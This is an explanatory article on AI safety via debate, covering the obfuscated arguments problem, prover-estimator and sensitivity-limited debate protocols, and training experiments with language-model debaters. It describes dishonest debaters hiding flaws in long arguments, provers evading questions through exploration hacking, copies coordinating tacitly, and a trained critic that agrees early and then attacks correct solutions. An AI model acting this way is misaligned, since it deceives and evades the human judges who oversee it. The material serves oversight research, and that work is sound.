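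Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in such a proof is much easier than factoring a 617-digit number. If nobody can find a mistake, the proof probably doesn't have one, but nobody would expect to find the factors even though they exist. One reader asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof. Barnes told Filan that the proof isn't very long, so the dishonest debater's excuse should sound weak.

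### The obfuscated arguments problem

The problem becomes serious when the honest argument is also too long to check. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion, with only a few flawed steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the flaws are, and a random search is unlikely to find one.

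The judge has to tell this apart from a long argument for a true conclusion, where the argument would fail if any of its many steps were wrong. In that case, the dishonest debater claims that the argument contains an error but says it can't find it. In both debates, one side says the argument is probably sound and the other says it probably isn't. The honest debater must also be unable to convince the judge that its opponent would have found a flaw if there were one, which separates these cases from RSA-2048.

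Suppose each argument has 1,000 steps, and the dishonest one has a single flaw. The judge checks ten steps at random. All ten will be correct in the honest argument, and there is a 99% chance they will be in the dishonest one. If a judge who started out undecided finds no flaw in those ten steps, they should be 50.25% confident that the argument is sound. To become 90% confident, the judge would need to check 889 steps without finding a flaw. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can do that much checking doesn't need a complicated debate. Both sides can write out their whole argument, and a model trained to imitate a human checker can read it.

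Such arguments are easy to construct in formal logic. Suppose F is false and the dishonest debater wants to prove it. It picks an unrelated statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, then claims "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, but the second is true, because in formal logic an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Exactly one of the claims is false, and a debater who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which.

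The dishonest debater can defend either claim in the same way, using another statement with a 50% chance of being true. After ten rounds, the full argument would have 1,024 final steps, only one of them false. The dishonest debater needs to write only one new statement per round, for the part its opponent has chosen to attack, so it never has to write most of these steps.

The dishonest debater looks for a claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true otherwise. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and support the false answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then defends this claim with others of the same kind. Eventually it will either be defending something true or have so many false assumptions to work with that it can prove almost anything.

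Even counting primes can go wrong in this way. Suppose the debaters know the correct total for a range of 1,024 blocks and can count a single block exactly, but must estimate anything larger. The dishonest debater claims eight primes too many and spreads the excess in line with its estimates. The honest debater has to guess which half contains more of the excess, and each guess discards about half of the remaining errors. If about eight blocks have a wrong count, the honest debater has less than a 1% chance of ending at one of them after ten guesses. Barnes and colleagues described a general version of this problem in 2019.

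### Why asking a copy doesn't help

Cross-examination catches a debater who changes what its terms mean, but a dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument without doing that. It can define every term, commit to every step, and give the same answers each time. Almost every step is true, so committing to them carries little risk.

A copy of the debater doesn't know where the flaw is either. If the honest debater asks which step is wrong, a truthful copy could only say that it doesn't know, and a dishonest one will say that none are. Repeating the question produces the same reply. The honest debater can't learn where to attack from these answers, even if it can predict all of them.

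The questioner could ask about every step, but debate was supposed to replace that kind of exhaustive search. The NEXP result avoids this problem only because it assumes debaters have unlimited computing power.

Asking for probabilities makes the honest debater's position clearer but doesn't settle the dispute. Barnes and Christiano had debaters assume, when giving each answer, that their opponent's earlier answers were correct. In the RSA-2048 debate, the honest debater can give a 50% chance that there is no factor below X. It can then give a 0% chance that there is none above X, assuming there is none below. This shows that the two claims can't both be true. But the honest debater knows this only because of its own proof, and the judge would have to trust that proof first.

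They therefore concluded that, when debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. This class contains questions with a full written proof that a checker can verify in polynomial time using random choices. MA is far smaller than NEXP, but it still includes arguments too large for a person to understand without help.

### What the human debates showed

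Barnes and Christiano said they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples about the iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In each case, the early steps gave no sign of which half of the argument contained the mistake, and the only way to find it seemed to be to check every step.

The researchers looked for features that might distinguish dishonest arguments from honest ones. A dishonest argument doesn't follow the reasoning that led the debater to its belief, but an honest one may not either. For example, a physicist may rely on an intuition that a layperson would accept only after a long explanation. Both kinds of argument were also long and depended on many steps all being right. Two honest arguments had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The largest gap between the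 debaters' probabilities for the final claims was about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

This is worrying, but it isn't strong experimental evidence. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown that dishonest debaters could do this. They had written and reviewed some arguments, and judged that someone with practice could get good at it. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically". In August 2020, Barnes had asked for outside volunteers to try to break the protocol. If they failed, she planned to involve more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins. Tests like that, with experts looking for the flaws, would show how often these arguments succeed.

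Experts may also find the arguments suspicious without being able to explain why. The same reader suggested that the honest debater start a debate about whether its opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that the expert might have only a feeling, gained from working many physics problems, that one approach is clean and another is messy. Barnes told Filan that she could sometimes tell the difference in mechanics, where arguments about energy tend to be simpler than arguments about forces. In quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like, and neither would most judges.

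### Attempts to repair it

The structured format, the payments and the extra question about which answer is better all failed to solve the problem. Barnes and Christiano had more hope for imitative generalisation, a method that aims to turn a model's experience into instructions that people can read and question.

Barnes explained imitative generalisation to Filan with photographs of dogs. If every husky in the training pictures is standing on snow, a model might learn to call any snowy picture a husky. Imitative generalisation instead searches for written instructions that seem reasonable to people beforehand and help them label the training pictures correctly. People would reject "look for snow" and accept "look for a large, fluffy dog like a wolf". They could then use those instructions to label new pictures, and a model could learn from their labels. A debater could point to instructions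 like these instead of trying to prove an intuition step by step. But Barnes said that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work, because the instructions have to be understandable to people and about as easy to learn as an ordinary neural network.

Later work changed the debate itself. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the debaters unequal roles and requires that small errors not overturn an argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) keeps that requirement but lets the opponent object directly when an argument is too fragile.

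In their example, Alice defends a claim that is true if most of the relevant published papers are correct and support it. Suppose she says that 66 of 99 papers meet both conditions. If her claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must fail at least one. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one-in-four chance of finding a bad paper, without knowing in advance where the error is.

If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single bad paper could overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to a single paper. Both sides agree at the start on how the papers determine the answer, so the judge can check this objection without deciding which papers are good. Bob also can't win by raising a false objection of this kind.

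Bob may need several rounds to narrow a paper down to a claim a person can judge. If he has a one-in-four chance of success in each of five rounds, he finds an error about once in 1,024 attempts. If every claim were split into 99 sub-claims in each round, five rounds would produce about 9.5 billion final claims to check. Li and colleagues prove that honest play is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other debater does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees this only on average, and its honest strategy depends on what the opponent does.

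The improvement is much smaller for arguments in which every step must be correct. If each claim depends on two others, Bob has a one-in-two chance of choosing the false one. His chance of choosing correctly in all ten rounds is one in 1,024, which is no better than searching all 1,024 final steps. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's verdicts without assuming anything about how they reach them.

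An honest debater therefore has to find an argument that still holds despite a few mistakes, or one short enough to check in full. The honest physics arguments from 2020 were often long and vulnerable to a single error, so under the new rules an honest debater could lose with them even though its answer was right.

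## Does giving the debaters different roles stop mirroring?

A debater can copy its opponent's accusation only if the rules let both sides accuse. In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the rules for prover-estimator debate, which don't let both sides accuse. One debater, the prover, answers the question and makes all the arguments. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each of the prover's claims is to be true.

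Giving the debaters different roles isn't enough by itself. If one model proposes an answer and another criticises it, the critic still has to find the mistake, and in an obfuscated argument neither side can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their scoring so that the estimator can keep a false argument from winning without finding the mistake.

### How a debate works

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a simplified account of the moves, and the full paper adds the opening:

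1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits its claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each sub-claim, which may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the two repeat the process on it.
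5. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

In earlier protocols, the opponent chose which sub-claim to pursue. When the prover chooses instead, even a dishonest one can benefit from the choice only by finding an estimate that is wrong and saying whether it is too high or too low.

In the last round, the scoring compares the estimate with the judge's verdict, which counts as 1 for true and 0 for false. A prover that said "too low" gains the verdict minus the estimate, and one that said "too high" gains the estimate minus the verdict. A prover that said "about right" gains nothing. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

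Earlier rounds test whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent with each other. A random draw marks each sub-claim true or false, using the probability the estimator gave it, and these results determine whether the larger claim counts as true. The scoring then compares that outcome with the probability the estimator had earlier given the larger claim.

Each round counts more than the one before, so an honest prover can recover from early losses. If the scoring tolerates errors of up to 10 percentage points, each round counts 80 times as much as the previous one. The prover also gets a small opening reward if a random draw using the estimator's opening odds matches its answer. With a single split before the judge decides, the opening reward is 1/6,400, the first round counts for 1/80 and the judge's round counts for 1.

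### Why the estimator need not find the flaw

Suppose a prover claims that a program works. The program has ten functions, and both debaters know from its output that exactly one has a bug, but neither can tell which. The judge has time to check one function. Under the older rules, the honest debater would have to guess which function is faulty, with a one-in-ten chance of being right.

Here the estimator gives the program a 0% chance of working and the first function a 90% chance of being correct. Its later estimates depend on the earlier ones, so it gives the tenth function no chance of being correct if the other nine are. The estimates for the functions therefore agree with the 0% for the program, and the prover gains nothing in the first round.

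The prover can then send the first function to the judge. If the prover says the 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. Saying the 90% is too high also averages to zero. By lying, the prover has given up the opening reward for admitting that the program doesn't work.

The 90% amounts to the claim "one of these is wrong, but I don't know which". In the RSA-2048 debate, the dishonest side could repeat that claim and leave the judge with two identical accusations. A prover can't do this, because it earns nothing for claiming that some estimate is wrong. It has to pick one and bet on the direction of the error.

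The estimator can't doubt everything either. If all ten functions are correct and the estimator gives each a 50% chance of being correct, an honest prover can send any of them to the judge, call the estimate too low and gain 0.5.

### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose the question is *n* bits long and the scoring tolerates errors of up to ε in each estimate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover with suitable arguments earns at least (1 − ε)/*n* on average, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, there is also an estimator that keeps the prover's average earnings close to 1/*n* times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, so a prover that lies more often earns less.

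The result about training assumes that the prover chooses a strategy first and the estimator then plays its best reply. At equilibrium, the prover answers more than 1 − 4ε of questions correctly. This lower bound is 96% if ε is 1%, but only 60% if ε is 10%. The prover must also know the answer to every sub-claim it raises in an honest argument.

The estimator must know roughly what the prover knows. When a reader asked what happens if only the prover knows where the flaw is, Irving replied that the two should be similar models and that the estimator should have access to the prover's thoughts or context. A stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

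The proof shows that the estimator can give probabilities that the prover can't, on average, tell apart from the truth. The computation required grows only modestly with the length of the question, but very fast with the number of sub-claims per round. The bound includes a factor of 2^2*q*^ for *q* sub-claims, which is about a million for ten. For a full argument of *n*² steps and an ε of 10%, the theorem's formula gives about 12,800 sub-claims per round, ignoring constant factors. The factor is then about 2^25,600^, which is more operations than any computer could carry out.

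A real estimator might do well with far less, but the proof doesn't show how to train one. It builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has for the questions debate is meant to settle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this procedure "cannot be run" and use it only to show that a good estimator exists.

### When a true argument is too fragile

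The guarantee for honest provers depends on stability, meaning that small changes in the sub-claims' probabilities must not change the answer much. In the theorem, if every sub-claim's probability changes by less than ε, the main claim's probability must change by less than ε/2. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of an argument in which someone who is 90% sure of each sub-claim should be about 95% sure of the conclusion.

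A proof with 100 steps that must all be correct fails this test. Suppose every step is correct, but a dishonest estimator gives the conclusion only a 37% chance. It can give each step a 99% chance, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 37%. The estimator is wrong by 63 percentage points about the conclusion, but the prover can't find a step where it's wrong by more than one point. If each step depends on another 100 steps, the estimator can spread that one-point error over them, about 0.01 points each.

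Suppose the conclusion rests on a majority of 99 pieces of evidence, all of them sound. If the estimator treats the pieces as independent, it would have to give each one only about a 48% chance of being sound to justify its 37%. The prover can send any piece to the judge and gain about 0.52.

Mirroring therefore survives in one form, where the dishonest estimator copies honest doubt instead of an honest accusation. An honest estimator facing a 100-step argument with one hidden flaw gives each step about a 99% chance of being correct, and a dishonest estimator can give the same estimates when all 100 steps are correct. A single check by the judge will rarely show the difference, since even the flawed argument passes 99 times in 100.

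Barnes made a related criticism in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary. She was impressed by the technical work, but said that the stability condition rules out any argument in which errors can build up, including proofs that need every step to be correct. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples from her original work on obfuscated arguments. She said that you could always avoid being fooled if you ignored every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part was recognising the honest ones.

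Some of those honest arguments may have sturdier versions. Barnes thought the human debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had used more independent lines of evidence. Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, was less sure how this would work for research advice, like advice on which experiment to run next. Such advice often rests on taste, and it's unclear what independent evidence for it would look like.

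Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a stable argument can replace a fragile one if there is enough independent evidence for each human judgement in the fragile argument. The new argument takes majority votes over the evidence at every level. Their construction needs more than three times as much evidence for each extra level, so an argument with five levels would need more than 243 independent pieces of evidence for every judgement.

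The protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. If 60 of 99 papers rely on the same faulty dataset, they can all be wrong, and the majority vote will make a false conclusion look secure. A failure of stability only stops honest provers from winning, but wrongly assuming independence can lead the protocol to accept a false answer.

### Could a prover hide behind "no answer"?

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider how a company might use this protocol to justify trusting an AI system that does research for it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The main worry here is that the system will sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. They write that the protocol returns no answer to questions without stable arguments, which would make it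 safe for every question but useful only for the others.

The published rules have no such outcome, because the prover always says yes or no. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead suggest checking how much the prover earns on average. If this stays below what an honest prover with stable arguments would earn, nobody should rely on its answers. A developer can use this check to detect that training has failed, but not to identify which individual answers to discard.

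A prover could use this outcome to evade questions. For example, to hide a flaw it has found in an experiment, it can give an argument that depends on a long chain of delicate steps even though it has a sturdier one. The developer can't distinguish this case from one in which no sturdy argument exists.

The payoffs discourage this, since the prover gives up the reward for a stable argument. In the example with ten functions, though, that reward is only 1/6,400, while one bet in the judge's round can win 0.1 or lose 0.9. Training could easily miss such a small difference. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in proportion to *n*.

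The prover might also never try the sturdier argument during training, in which case training can't reward it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and treat it as a major gap in their safety case. One idea they suggest is sampling many attempts from a trusted model to estimate how much reward a capable prover should have been able to find. They don't yet know how to get robust guarantees.

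Evasion of this kind is less dangerous than stalling in ordinary debate, where the judge still has to pick a winner and may pick the wrong one. If the developer actually discards the answer, the evasive prover can withhold the truth but can't get a falsehood accepted. How much this matters depends on which questions go unanswered. A research system that fails only when asked about flaws in its own work could still do a lot of harm.

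### What the protocol loses by dropping cross-examination

Buhl and colleagues point out that prover-estimator debate, unlike cross-examination, doesn't catch a prover that defines a term differently in different sub-claims. In the iceberg argument, for example, the prover could split "the water spills over" into the sub-claims that the iceberg's displacement increases and that, if it increases, the water spills over. The judge would accept either sub-claim on its own because "displacement" is ambiguous.

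An honest estimator gives the conclusion a 0% chance, so it must also doubt one of the sub-claims. The prover sends that sub-claim to the judge, calls the estimate too low and wins when the judge accepts it. If the estimator instead correctly predicts that the judge will accept both sub-claims and gives each 100%, those estimates contradict its 0% for the conclusion, and the prover still wins.

A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary described the same trap arising when the judge has a consistent bias, such as rating any claim with a negative tone as improbable. The prover writes the sub-claims and picks which one the judge sees, so it can force the estimator to contradict either the judge or itself. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue.

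The formal rules keep one safeguard similar to a snapshot copy. In the last round, the prover must supply the basic facts behind its claim without seeing the rest of the debate, so it can't adjust them to suit how the debate has gone. But it can still change the meaning of the sub-claims built on those facts. Buhl and colleagues hope that future protocols can combine elements of cross-examination and prover-estimator debate.

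### Limiting sensitivity instead of estimating probabilities

The later protocol by Li and colleagues covers the same class of problems but replaces the stability assumption with a limit the debaters can check during the debate. Before picking one of Alice's sub-claims at random, Bob measures how easily errors among them could overturn her conclusion. If the result is above the limit, Alice loses immediately.

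The measure is called fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest sum of weights across all sub-claims that meets this condition. If Alice's conclusion is false and Bob picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, his chance of picking a false one is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

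In the earlier example, where at least 17 of Alice's 66 supporting papers must be wrong, a weight of 1/17 on each paper is enough, for a total of about 3.9. The table compares this with more fragile arguments, assuming every round has the same form and Alice hides as few errors as she can.

| Alice's argument in each round | Sensitivity | Debates needed, on average, to reach an error after five rounds |
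|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support her, and she needs a majority | 3.9 | about 880 |
| 50 of 99 papers support her, and she needs a majority | 50 | 312 million |
| All 99 steps are correct, and she needs every one | 99 | 9.5 billion |

Bob doesn't have to estimate any probabilities, so he can't defeat a sturdy argument by copying honest doubt. An honest Alice whose arguments stay within the limit wins every debate, however Bob plays. Alice can't evade a question by making her argument fragile on purpose, because she then loses the debate instead of ending it without an answer. But the judge can't treat that loss as proof that her answer was false, since some true answers may have only fragile arguments.

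Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable under these rules, because honest play no longer depends on what the other side does.

The drawback is that the debate may have to be repeated many times. With a limit of 4 and five rounds, catching a dishonest Alice with 99% probability could take about 4,700 debates, each ending in a human judgement. Raising the limit to 10 would admit more fragile arguments, but could reduce the chance of catching a lie in one debate from one in 1,024 to one in 100,000.

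Li and colleagues give a lower bound on the number of human judgements needed by any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box. For an argument with a sensitivity of 4 in each of five rounds, any such protocol that is right 99% of the time needs at least about 1,000 judgements.

### Training language models to play the game

The theorems show that good strategies exist, but they don't show that language models will learn them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models in prover-estimator debate and concluded that the game's incentives "do not reliably translate" into equilibria that models can learn.

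Their questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model with about a billion parameters. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human judge and checked each final claim several times, and a majority vote decided the result. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question in each batch. It updated the estimator every iteration and the prover every fifth, which roughly follows Brown-Cohen and colleagues' advice to let the estimator adapt between changes to the prover.

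Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Guan and Hou also tried versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, but the estimator's errors still fluctuated heavily and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The largest model took four days to train for 120 iterations.

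In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's sub-claims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage. The prover should have been able to beat this estimator easily by picking a sub-claim that the passage clearly supports and calling the estimate too low, which would have gained it about 0.5. Its failure to learn this suggests that it wasn't responding to the incentives at all, rather than responding to bad ones.

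Guan and Hou describe the problem as a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way language models learn. Incoherent sub-claims make the judge's verdicts noisy, noisy verdicts make it harder for the estimator to learn, and a poor estimator gives the prover little useful feedback. They say the failures are structural and not just due to model size, but they also list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates as likely causes. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

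The title refers to "incentive misalignment", but Guan and Hou didn't train the estimator on the protocol's incentives. In the protocol, the estimator's payoff is the prover's loss. They instead trained it to minimise the Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the judge's verdict on each sub-claim. This is a sensible way to teach honest probabilities, but it needs a verdict on every sub-claim it scores, and debate is supposed to make most of those verdicts unnecessary.

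The judge was also much more capable than the debaters, whereas debate is meant for a weaker judge. The theorem assumes that the prover can answer its own sub-claims, that its honest arguments are stable, and that the estimator plays close to its best reply. These models probably met none of those conditions, judging by the transcript and the training results.

The fault therefore lies mostly in the implementation, and the results don't contradict the theorem. But the theory leaves open whether ordinary training can reach the right equilibrium in a realistic time, and Buhl and colleagues had already written that they had only weak evidence that it could. Guan and Hou's experiment adds a practical reason for doubt, since the models couldn't produce coherent sub-claims, let alone choose the best one to dispute.

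Guan and Hou suggest fixing these problems in order: make the judge's verdicts reliable, get coherent sub-claims from a model before any training, and train the estimator on those sub-claims until its probabilities are good. Only then would they train both debaters together and give them arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. Their experiment included no such arguments, so it didn't test whether an estimator can resist obfuscation.

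## What happens when the debaters are language models?

The small models in Guan and Hou's experiment could barely play the game. Larger language models can learn to win debates, and several teams published experiments with them in 2026. Cross-examination also requires a model's copies to answer without knowing what happened later in the debate, and without a secret way of agreeing on what to say.

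### How independent are the copies?

A snapshot copy of a language model is easy to make because the model's only record of a debate is the text it reads before each reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that an operator can run several copies of the model, or query the same one after removing earlier messages. To copy a debater as it was in round 2, the operator removes everything after round 2 from the text.

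The operator also has to decide whether to keep the private reasoning that many models now produce before they write a visible answer. If a debater privately decided that "the iceberg" meant only the ice, a copy with access to that reasoning can report it. A copy that sees only the visible text has to guess, and an honest debater's copies might guess differently. The 2019 rule calls for copying the debater right after it wrote the statement, which suggests keeping the private reasoning.

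All the copies still share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how much error such copies share, using 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. On any one question, a model's answers scattered independently around their average. But that average was often far from the truth, and for the typical model this shared error made up about 91% of the variation in error across questions. Averaging the answers of thirty copies gave an error only 1.7% lower than that of a single answer.

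The independent scatter supports the earlier calculation about asking a copy ten times, which assumed that the replies were independent. The shared error changes the risk to an honest debater. If its copies are wrong 1% of the time but share all their mistakes, an opponent who asks ten times has only a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer to quote, instead of the 10% calculated earlier. But when one copy is wrong, they all are, so the honest debater has no correct replies to set against the wrong one, though an opponent running on the same model may well believe the wrong answer too. Questions about what a phrase means are quite different from numerical estimates, so the real chance could be anywhere between 1% and 10%.

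A developer could use different models for the debaters or the judge to avoid shared blind spots, but this may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models often choose the same wrong answer. Two related Llama models, one of which could also read images, agreed 97% of the time when both were wrong. Models from the same developer agreed more often than others, as did more accurate models.

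Shared weights might also let a dishonest debater's copies match each other without having any meaning in mind. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on games in which players who can't communicate try to pick the same option. The models often did as well as people or better, but people did clearly better on one set of questions where the obvious choice depended on culture. Models from the same family coordinated best. More reasoning didn't help, and one model often reasoned at length and then picked the first option in the list.

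Suppose a dishonest debater's copies all tend to pick the first option they are given. Asked whether "the iceberg" means only the ice or the ice and the air, all ten say only the ice. The honest debater can plan its attack around that answer as well as any other. It can also reverse the options, and the copies will contradict themselves. A shared habit of refusing to answer would be harder to deal with, because the copies could call the question badly framed however the honest debater worded it.

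### Why training might never settle

A dishonest debater benefits when its copies agree with each other but its opponent can't predict what they will say. Barnes and colleagues illustrated this with a rock-paper-scissors game in which teammates lose unless they choose the same move, but have no secret way to agree on one.

If one team always plays rock, the other team plays paper and wins. Random play, which works well in the ordinary game, fails here because teammates who choose at random match only a third of the time. Opponents who both play rock beat the random team seven times in nine, because they win whenever it fails to match or matches on scissors.

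Barnes and colleagues only suspected that cross-examination has no equilibrium, but this is easy to prove for this small game. If the game counts as a draw when both teams fail to match, then whatever one team does, the other has a fixed move that wins more often than it loses. Two teams can't both win more often than they lose against each other, so at least one always has a reason to change its strategy.

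In the iceberg debate, training might teach the copies to say "only the ice" until the honest debater learns to expect it, then switch to "the ice and the air", and later switch back. This switching would matter more in a long argument, where the honest debater has to predict which of many questions are worth asking, than for a single phrase, where it can hear the answer before it attacks.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton looked for cycles in their August 2026 training runs at Google DeepMind by pairing debaters with opponents from slightly earlier and later stages of training. Both sides improved at first and then roughly levelled off, with no clear cycling. But neither side had to make its answers match those of its own copies, so the runs did not test the problem in the rock-paper-scissors game.

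The game also assumes that every player knows what the others will do. The objection that two copies might each study only their own puzzle is a fair one for current experiments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton used the same weights for both debaters, but each debater reasoned privately and saw only the other's visible text. The suggested remedy was to share activations, the intermediate values that a network computes as it reads and writes. The honest debater could then learn which interpretation its opponent has in mind, but the dishonest debater could also learn which question is coming. The snapshot copy would have to compute its activations from the earlier text alone, because otherwise it would learn about the later rounds.

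*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which debaters can also use transparency tools, which examine how a model works internally, on earlier copies of each other. These tools might handle refusals better than questions can. If a copy says that neither reading of "the iceberg" is right, the tool might show that it had settled on one when it wrote the sentence. The tool would have to identify meanings reliably. A debater rewarded for exposing deception would also have a reason to report deception even when there was none.

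### A critic that agrees first and attacks last

In July 2026, a team from MATS, a mentored research programme in AI safety, reported training runs in which a critic learned something close to evasion. The team used the harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition maths questions. Qwen3-30B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, played both debaters, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. In the longer version of the game, one debater proposed a solution, the other criticised it, the proposer replied, and the critic spoke last. The judge then accepted or rejected the solution.

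The proposer's solutions to new problems became more accurate during training. With the Llama judge, debate did better than rewarding the proposer on the judge's opinion alone, but worse than rewarding it for correct answers. The judge's verdicts, however, got much worse. After about 50 training steps of the longer game, the judge was rejecting many more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to harshly criticize solutions whether or not they were right. The critic often began by agreeing that the solution looked correct, then declared it wrong in the last turn. When Qwen3-30B itself was the judge, its verdicts worsened more slowly.

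The proposer could improve while the judge got worse because the training compared each solution's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 70% of wrong ones, and later accepts 30% and 10%. It still accepts correct solutions 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so training still favors correct answers.

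These results come from one run of each version, and the team put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic. The team also did not compare the trained critic with an untrained one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why the team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words.

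When a solution is correct, the critic is the dishonest debater. It agrees with the proposer at first, so the proposer has nothing to rebut and wastes its only reply. The critic then attacks when the proposer can no longer answer. People in the 2019 debates avoided commitment by staying vague, whereas this critic takes a definite position and then abandons it.

A judge who reads both of the critic's turns also already has the two conflicting statements that cross-examination is meant to produce. If the judge gives more weight to emphatic language than to the contradiction, a third statement from a snapshot copy may not change its decision.

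### Would questioning an earlier copy expose it?

Nobody seems to have tried this on such a critic, but under the 2019 rules the proposer could presumably wait until the critic agrees with the solution, then ask a copy of the critic, "Which step, if any, is wrong?" If the copy names a step, the proposer can defend that step in its reply, and the critic can no longer surprise it. If the copy says that every step is right, the proposer can quote that answer before the critic's final turn. The proposer gives up little by quoting it, since it has no objection to answer.

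The critic's answer could be more useful than its first turn. A critic that says "I checked all five steps and found no mistake" has much less room to change its position later than one that says "This looks correct." But the proposer has to ask before it sees the final turn, because after that it can no longer show the judge anything.

A question could also expose a critic that changes what it means by "correct". In its late attacks, the critic often complained that a solution was incomplete or wasn't a proof. A critic could claim that such an attack was consistent with its earlier agreement, because it had only meant that the final answer was correct. The proposer can ask a copy of the critic whether "correct" refers to the final answer or to every step of the working. Barnes and colleagues designed the rule for this kind of ambiguity.

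An honest critic may also miss an error on first reading and notice it while writing its final turn. Under the 2019 instructions, the judge could mistake this change of mind for a lie. The copy can show what the critic said earlier, but not whether the critic was holding something back. The judge would do better to ask whether the late objection names a step the judge can check. An objection such as "Line 4 divides by zero" deserves attention even from a critic that has changed sides, unlike a general complaint about rigour.

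Training would also change the copies, because they run on the critic's weights. If the critic started losing debates because of their answers, it could learn to open with "I haven't finished checking", and its copies could learn to say the same. The late reversal would then become an ordinary refusal, which is the case the 2019 rules handle worst.

### Who should have the last word?

The MATS team suggested penalising the critic heavily if the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. But somebody has to decide whether the proposer has shown it. The Llama judge had already failed to recognise spurious critiques, and a proposer that benefits from the penalty would call every critique spurious. A quotation from a snapshot copy could make the decision easier when the critic has contradicted itself, but not when it has been consistently wrong.

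The team also suggested having both sides write their final statements at the same time, so that the critic can't tailor its last turn to the proposer's. In the discussion of *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a former competitive debater who works on AI debate pointed out that the critic can still save its attack until the end, and that the judge will still read one statement after the other. Where several samples of a judge model vote on each debate, half could read the proposer's statement first and half the critic's, which would at least split any advantage of coming second between the two sides.

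American policy debate bans new arguments in closing speeches and changes the speaking order so that the side proposing a plan speaks first and last. Under similar rules, the maths critic could not use its final turn to attack a step it had accepted earlier, and the proposer could reply to anything the critic said in that turn.

The ban has to be enforced, and a judge that gives in to a forceful closing speech may not check whether the argument in it is new. A second model could remove new arguments before the judge sees them, but it would need to recognise old arguments that had been reworded. The ban would also stop the critic from raising errors it found late, so some wrong solutions would win.

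The former debater also suggested using the payments that Barnes and Christiano introduced for choosing where to recurse. If the critic says something badly wrong at the end, the proposer can give up a little reward for another round. If a win is again worth 100 points and an extra round takes away 2, the proposer should request one whenever that would raise its chance of winning by more than two percentage points. This works well if the judge listens to explanations, but if the judge mostly favours whoever spoke last, the critic will want to request the next round too, and both will keep giving up points until the debate reaches its limit.

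### What extra turns do in other experiments

Brown-Cohen and Kenton tried giving the proposer the last word. They trained a model about as strong as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. With a critic, the proposer's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

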